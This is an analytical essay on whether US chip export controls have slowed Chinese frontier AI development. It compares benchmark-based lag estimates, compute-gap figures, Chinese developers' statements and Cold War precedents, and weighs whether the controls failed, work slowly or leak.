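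The controls can also delay the release of open models. If Chinese developers publish the strongest ones, a chip shortage in China delays them for users in other countries, such as Brazil, and for criminals. Distillation counteracts this delay. When a Chinese developer trains a model on the outputs of a closed American one and then publishes the weights, any skills the model gained become available to people who could never have bought access to the original, including those whom Anthropic or OpenAI would have refused.

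Foreign users can't be sure that the supply of open Chinese models will last. Some newer Chinese licences require big commercial users to agree separate terms with the developer, and the House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered keeping the best models from foreigners. If Beijing did this, companies such as Airbnb could keep the versions they had downloaded, but they would need another source for better ones.

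## Have the controls slowed frontier AI in the excluded countries?

Zhipu built one of the world's best open models while it was on the US Entity List. Either the controls did little to hold it back, or it would have built a better model sooner without them. Nobody can be sure which, because we can't observe what Zhipu would have built if China had kept buying Nvidia's best chips.

Economists often deal with this problem by finding a similar country that the policy didn't affect, but no other country has China's combination of engineers, money and domestic demand. France comes closest to showing what unrestricted access to chips achieves on its own, since its leading developer, Mistral, could buy as many as it could afford. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Mistral's Medium 3 scores 134.9, while the version of DeepSeek's R1 from the same month, May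 2025, scores 141.8. Other things clearly matter besides chips, so China could do well even if the shortage holds it back a lot.

Nearly all the evidence is about China, because Russia and Iran have no developer close enough to the frontier for anyone to measure a slowdown.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI calculates the capability lag by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding the last day on which the best American model was no better. It treats scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It peaked at 14 months, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024, and never fell below four months.

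Epoch AI reports that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This is a fair substitute for a Chinese figure because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. But the gap in points was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took about eight months to get from one to the other, so four months may be too low.

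The US government runs its own tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. In April, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a statistical method from school testing that rates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, then estimates the chance of success from the difference. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving.

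DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro level with American models that were only two months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests:

| Test | Are the tasks public? | V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No, but some outsiders may have seen them | 46% | 79% |
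| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | No | 44% | 78% |

Public tasks can end up in a model's training data, and developers can practise for them. The older tests have also become so easy that they no longer separate good models from very good ones. CAISI's private tests avoid both problems, and CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results. But it gives five subjects equal weight, and V4-Pro took only one test each in abstract reasoning and cybersecurity, two of its worst subjects. A different weighting could have produced a shorter estimated lag.

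CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a smaller gap. It judged Zhipu's June model to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, the model matched Anthropic's four-month-old Opus 4.6. But the results for GLM-5.2 don't include ARC-AGI-2, so the drop from eight months to six may be partly due to a change of tests. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than V4-Pro, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80%.

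Most lag estimates compare release dates, which leaves out the time developers hold finished models before releasing them. One forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, puts the lag at under two months for released models in spring 2026, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April and slightly outscored February's Opus 4.6 on a public index. But Anthropic already had Mythos in February, and Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within weeks of finishing it, so the commenter raises the estimate to about six months. This is one person's rough reasoning, but the lag between finished models is longer than the lag between releases whenever American companies hold models back longer than Chinese companies do.

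Claims that China has caught up rest mostly on public comparisons. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). The Index has taken such percentages from Arena, a website where people read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The best models have Arena ratings of around 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,500 points to every rating, the same 40-point lead would be only 1.3%.

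The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) contrasts the 2.7% with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The 2025 edition of the Index gave those two numbers as differences in scores on a knowledge test and a programming test, so the contrast probably mixes two kinds of measurement. The 2025 edition also gave the gap as a percentage, which fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses this fall to argue that AI leads disappear quickly, but if the gap was 2.7% a year later, it had stopped shrinking.

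Other percentage estimates of China's AI gap with the US kept falling. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the year before (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October, the state newspaper China Daily was reporting a gap of about 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

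Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much depends on the test. When it came out in July, it ranked above Opus 4.8 on Arena, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American cushion of six to 12 months "may have collapsed". On the 35 tests that Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

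A week later, the British and American testing institutes published a much less favorable assessment of K3's hacking skills (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They asked K3 to write attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes called these results preliminary. Hacking may be an unusually weak subject for K3, but governments have good reason to care about the gap there.

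| Chinese model | Basis of the comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best available, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average |
| V4-Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's chosen tests | 2 months |
| V4-Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | 8 months |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | Public index, released models only | Under 2 months |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | Allowing for unreleased Mythos | About 6 months |
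| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's tests | 6 months |

CAISI's results deserve more weight than the developers' own, because CAISI uses some private tests and doesn't choose tests to make a model look good. Using its full set of tests, most of them public, CAISI estimates that the lag was six to eight months in the first half of 2026, about the same as Epoch AI's average for the previous three years.

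### Does the compute gap explain the lag?

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The estimate includes domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world total of 20 million at about an eighth.

ChinaTalk has also estimated the total by working backwards from what Chinese chatbots, businesses and surveillance systems need. The estimate depends heavily on the share of chips in use at any moment, which ChinaTalk assumes to be 20%. Changing that assumption by one percentage point moves the estimate by 186,000 H100-equivalents, which implies a total of roughly 3.7 million. The two methods give fairly similar results, considering how little Chinese companies disclose.

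Estimates based on ownership give China a slightly smaller share. Epoch AI divides chip sales among owners using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses these data to calculate that China has about 11% of the world's AI computing capacity, measured in gigawatts. Measuring by electricity overstates China's share, because Huawei's chips use more power for the same work, but counting only the chips a country owns leaves out those it rents. An older Epoch AI count of large clusters put China's share at 15% in May 2025 and the United States' at about three quarters. The two estimates count different things, so the lower figure isn't good evidence that China's share has shrunk.

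The gap between individual companies is wider. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic probably had more than a million. OpenAI's total was about 60% of ChinaTalk's central estimate for all of China.

The largest known training runs are even further apart. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 and that Alibaba used 1.5 × 10²⁵ to train Qwen3-Max, both in 2025. It labels both figures speculative. Moonshot may have used slightly more than Alibaba to train Kimi K3. The total would be about 2 × 10²⁵ if Moonshot trained the model on as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

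The lag formula converts each of these gaps into an expected delay. As before, the table uses an assumed growth rate of 15- to 50-fold a year for the frontier's effective compute.

| Comparison | Compute gap | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, large clusters, May 2025 | 5 | 5–7 months |
| Three quarters of the world total and ChinaTalk's estimate for China | 5.4 | 5–7 months |
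| Anthropic's 2025 spending and that of MiniMax and Zhipu combined | More than 10 | More than 7–10 months |
| Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max | 33 | 11–16 months |

The observed lag of six to eight months fits the national gap in computing power well. It is shorter than expected from the gap between companies, and much shorter than expected from the gap between the largest training runs. Distillation, published research and the exchange of staff could all explain why Chinese developers do better than their own computing power implies.

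Grok 4 is also a poor guide to what a large training run can achieve. Training it took about 100 times as many operations as training a Qwen3 model that Alibaba released 16 days later, yet Grok 4 scores only two points higher on Epoch AI's index, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores higher than both, and Epoch AI speculatively estimates that its training took about an eighth as many operations as Grok 4's.

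Most of the compute gap would exist without export controls, so even a close match between the gap and the lag is weak evidence of the controls' effect. If the controls cause about a quarter of the gap, as the AI Futures Project's figures imply, they account for one and a half to two months of a six-to-eight-month lag. A real effect of that size could easily go undetected in these measurements, because the choice of tests alone changed V4-Pro's measured lag by six months.

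### What Chinese developers report

Several Chinese developers have publicly complained about a shortage of chips. In November 2025 Tencent told investors that it would spend less that year than planned because it could not get enough AI chips. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power. He estimated that American companies had ten to a hundred times as much. That is far larger than the gap between the two countries as a whole, though it may be realistic for research teams.

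The latest reports describe delays. In November 2026, Reuters reported, citing unnamed insiders, that Zhipu had missed its target of releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing power. In that case, Kimi K4 would arrive in mid-2027. Citing The Information, KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) adds that Nvidia chips in other countries had been decisive for developing Kimi K3.

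Moonshot's estimate would make sense if about half of its training capacity were abroad, since losing half its chips would double the time needed for the same work. But the November rule still allows small rentals and lets BIS approve larger ones.

The new chip rule also can't explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November date. The rule took effect only a week before Reuters' report, and existing data centers have until February to comply. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation. The rule may still push the launch from the end of the year into 2027.

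Moonshot's customers have noticed limits too. When the company released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, people paying 199 yuan ($28) a month complained that a few complex tasks used up most of their allowance. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) reports that one developer sent 49 test requests through two higher-priced subscriptions, one on the old plan and one on the new, and calculated that the old plan had been worth 1.94 times as much. Moonshot had turned down business partnerships in 2024 because it lacked computing power. Use of AI models in China then grew almost fourfold in six months, to about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026.

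Yet Moonshot also cut its API price by about a third with the same release. A company with a severe shortage would be more likely to raise prices, unless the new model was much cheaper to run. OpenAI and Anthropic have also limited use when demand outgrew their supply, so a limit on subscriptions doesn't prove that export controls are to blame.

All these people have reasons to stress the shortage. A research leader may want a larger share of the company's chips. Zhipu has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 and plans to sell shares in Shanghai, so it needs to explain delays to investors, and blaming US export controls is more comfortable than admitting that training went badly. Insiders may also hope to influence the rule while BIS is taking comments.

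Other incentives point the opposite way. Beijing wants its companies to rely on Chinese chips, so Moonshot probably dislikes people revealing how much K3 relied on Nvidia. Tencent's statement is stronger evidence than an anonymous one because a listed company can get into legal trouble for misleading its investors. Together, the statements are good evidence that chips are scarce and that this slows some work, but much weaker evidence of how many months China has lost. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* may prove right about what lies ahead, but its prediction doesn't measure what happened over the past four years.

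### Before and after each rule

If chip controls slow Chinese AI, its lag behind American AI should grow after each new rule. The first rule, in October 2022, has no baseline because Epoch AI's index begins in January 2023. Since then, the measured lag has mostly shrunk, from 14 months in spring 2024 to as little as four. Factors other than the controls probably explain this. Chinese companies began investing heavily in chatbots only after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they could learn from open models that American companies published.

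The date of the first rule is a poor starting point for measuring the controls' effect, because Nvidia kept selling the A800 and H800 to China for another year. The October 2023 rule stopped those sales, but DeepSeek released V3, trained on H800s, more than a year later. Companies use chips for several years, and they bought many in the months before each deadline.

A shortage therefore builds up gradually. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI (2026). At that pace, about 70% of capacity is less than a year old. A country that could buy nothing would have 30% of its expected computing power after one year and 9% after two. The lag formula implies that each year of a complete cutoff would add four to five months of delay. China never faced a complete cutoff, so its yearly delay should have been much smaller. The delay would also have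 shown up only after companies had installed new chips and spent months training models on them.

The H20 ban of April 2025 looks like a better test, because it came suddenly. Epoch AI's scores around that time appear to tell a clear story:

| End of month | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 (146.8) | Qwen3 (139.4) | 7.4 points |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (147.4) | Qwen3, July version (145.3) | 2.2 points |
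| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) | Qwen3-Max (145.3) | 8.7 points |

China almost caught up in the first three months, but its best score did not improve for the rest of the year, while American models did. Someone could therefore have concluded in July 2025 that the ban had failed, and in December that it had worked after a short delay.

The ban probably removed too little computing power to have caused either change. Nvidia had been selling about $4.6 billion of H20s a quarter. At an assumed $12,000 each, that is about 380,000 chips, but an H20 has only 15% of an H100's TPP. Each quarter without them would have deprived China of the equivalent of about 57,000 H100s, or 2% of ChinaTalk's total. Six quarters would have added only about two weeks to the lag. The loss mattered more for running models, because the H20 has fast memory, but Epoch AI's index doesn't measure how many people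 can use a model.

The timing of individual releases can easily produce swings like these. A lag grows by a day each day until the follower releases a better model, so a single strong or late release can change it by months. Researchers would need a longer record to separate a small effect of the controls from this noise.

### Evidence from companies and the Cold War

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a New York Fed paper, studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% relative to what the market would have predicted, an average loss of $857 million per company and $130 billion in total. The suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover, but the paper found no sign that they replaced those customers with new ones at home or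 in allied countries.

This is useful evidence about the harm to the United States, but it doesn't measure the harm to Chinese AI. It also may not apply to Nvidia, which had far more orders from other customers than it could fill.

Han, Jiang and Mei used patent data to study Chinese companies in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*. In fields where Chinese and American technologies grew apart, Chinese companies filed more patents but had lower productivity and market value. That pattern would fit an industry that puts more effort into replacing foreign technology and gets less from that effort. But patents vary widely in quality, and the study mostly covers years before the AI chip controls. It also measures technological separation in general, which has many causes besides American policy.

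Cold War export controls have a much longer record. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated limits on sales of computers and other technology to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers instead of developing its own designs further. The first copies appeared around 1972, about eight years after IBM announced the originals. Copying gave Soviet users access to a large stock of Western software, but it also meant that Soviet designers had to wait for IBM's designs.

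Western controls were only one cause of the delay. Soviet computer makers had little competition, and their customers often had to accept whatever the plan assigned. Smuggling also weakened the controls. Although the Soviet Union didn't catch up, American intelligence agencies believed in the 1980s that illegal purchases had helped it cut its lag in microelectronics roughly in half over a decade.

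CoCom also had costs for the countries that imposed it. A 1987 report by the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that national security export controls had cost the American economy about $9.3 billion and reduced employment by 188,000 jobs in 1985.

The Soviet lag in computing lasted for decades despite spying and smuggling, which gives some support to the view that the chip controls will work slowly. But China is a very different target, with fiercely competitive private companies, a huge electronics industry and access to most of the world's published AI research. Chinese engineers can also download AI models almost as good as the newest ones, while Soviet engineers had no such access to IBM's computers. The Soviet comparison fits chipmaking, where China still lacks a few machines that are extremely hard to copy, better than it fits AI models.

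### Training, service and military use

A chip shortage can lower the quality of the best model or reduce the number of people who use it, and either can happen without much of the other. The evidence is strongest for an effect on service. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both limited what customers can do, and DeepSeek directly blamed a lack of advanced chips.

DeepSeek seems to be limited by the number of chips it has rather than the cost of each answer. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones. By April 2026, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests that CAISI compared. These comparisons use customer prices, which may not cover DeepSeek's costs, but they suggest that efficient design has offset much of the hardware disadvantage on each task. Even with efficient design,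 DeepSeek doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone at once.

The effect on training is less clear. China's largest known training runs are far smaller than the largest American ones, and Chinese companies have described trade-offs between using chips for research and for customers. But American developers' runs also vary greatly in size, and size does not closely predict their results. The shortage has probably delayed Chinese models by a month or more, with a large margin of error in both directions. A larger effect is harder to believe because Chinese developers have not gone a year or two without producing competitive models.

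BIS gave military uses as a main reason for the controls, but the military effect is the hardest to measure because no public test compares the Chinese armed forces' AI systems with American ones. Many military tasks, such as summarising documents, need only an open model and a few smuggled servers.

A Cold War case suggests that even a small amount of equipment can matter to a military buyer. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviet Union milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers. Some analysts later pointed out that Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived, so it is unclear how much the sale helped. But a navy could plausibly benefit from a handful of machines, while a chatbot for a billion people needs hundreds of thousands of chips. Controls on large quantities are therefore badly suited to stopping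 military uses that need only a little equipment.

The controls could matter more for military tasks that need many copies of a strong model, such as searching thousands of networks for weaknesses at once. K3's poor results in hacking tests suggest that model quality still limited such work in July 2026, but they don't show whether more chips would have removed that limit.

### Did they fail, work slowly or leak?

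Supporters and opponents of the controls often look at the same facts but disagree about what would have happened without them. One view is that the controls failed. If so, Chinese developers should stay close to the frontier as restrictions tighten, because better methods and domestic chips make up for what they have lost. Improving public test scores fit this view, as does Zhipu's progress while on the Entity List. CAISI's evaluations fit it less well, because the lags they found are not clearly shorter than Epoch AI's older average. The complaints about chips are also hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim, that Chinese developers don't need Nvidia, because a company that didn't need Nvidia would not expect the time between its models to double after losing access.

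Others argue that the controls work with a delay because stockpiled H800s and H20s hid their effect for several years. They expect the lag to grow as those chips meet less of a frontier developer's needs. The lag had not clearly grown by mid-2026, but China's supply of new chips gives some reason to expect that it will. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, which implies about 1.1 million for all Chinese chipmakers. That total is about 5% of what Epoch expects Nvidia alone to sell, and well below China's existing share of the world's computing power. Unless foreign chips fill the difference, China's share will fall. Each time it halves relative to America's, the lag formula adds two to three months.

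The third reading is that the controls leaked too much for anyone to judge them. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025 was smuggled, and Moonshot developed K3 with rented Nvidia chips. In that case, the short lag is better evidence of gaps in the rules than of what happens when China lacks chips. This reading predicts that the lag will grow soon after a gap closes, while the delay theory predicts that it will grow more slowly, even if the gaps stay open.

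The leak theory fits the available data best, because the observed lag matches the total computing power that China could use, including chips the controls were meant to block. But the theory could become an excuse, since supporters of almost any failed policy can say that it wasn't properly enforced. A control that always leaks has failed in practice, even if it would have worked without leaks.

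The November 2026 rule should provide a better test, since it targets the largest gap. There are already small signs that it is affecting the market. The Business Times reports that data centers in Asia have started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 to $7.19, between the end of October and 24 November. The price drop may have nothing to do with the rule, because rental prices often fall as chips age.

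If Zhipu and Moonshot keep to their old schedules in 2027 and do well on private tests, it will be much harder to argue that access to foreign chips was essential. Long delays would support the other two readings, but they would be difficult to interpret because American companies are also blocking distillation more effectively. A developer that loses its rented chips and its best source of training data in the same few months may not know which loss did more damage.
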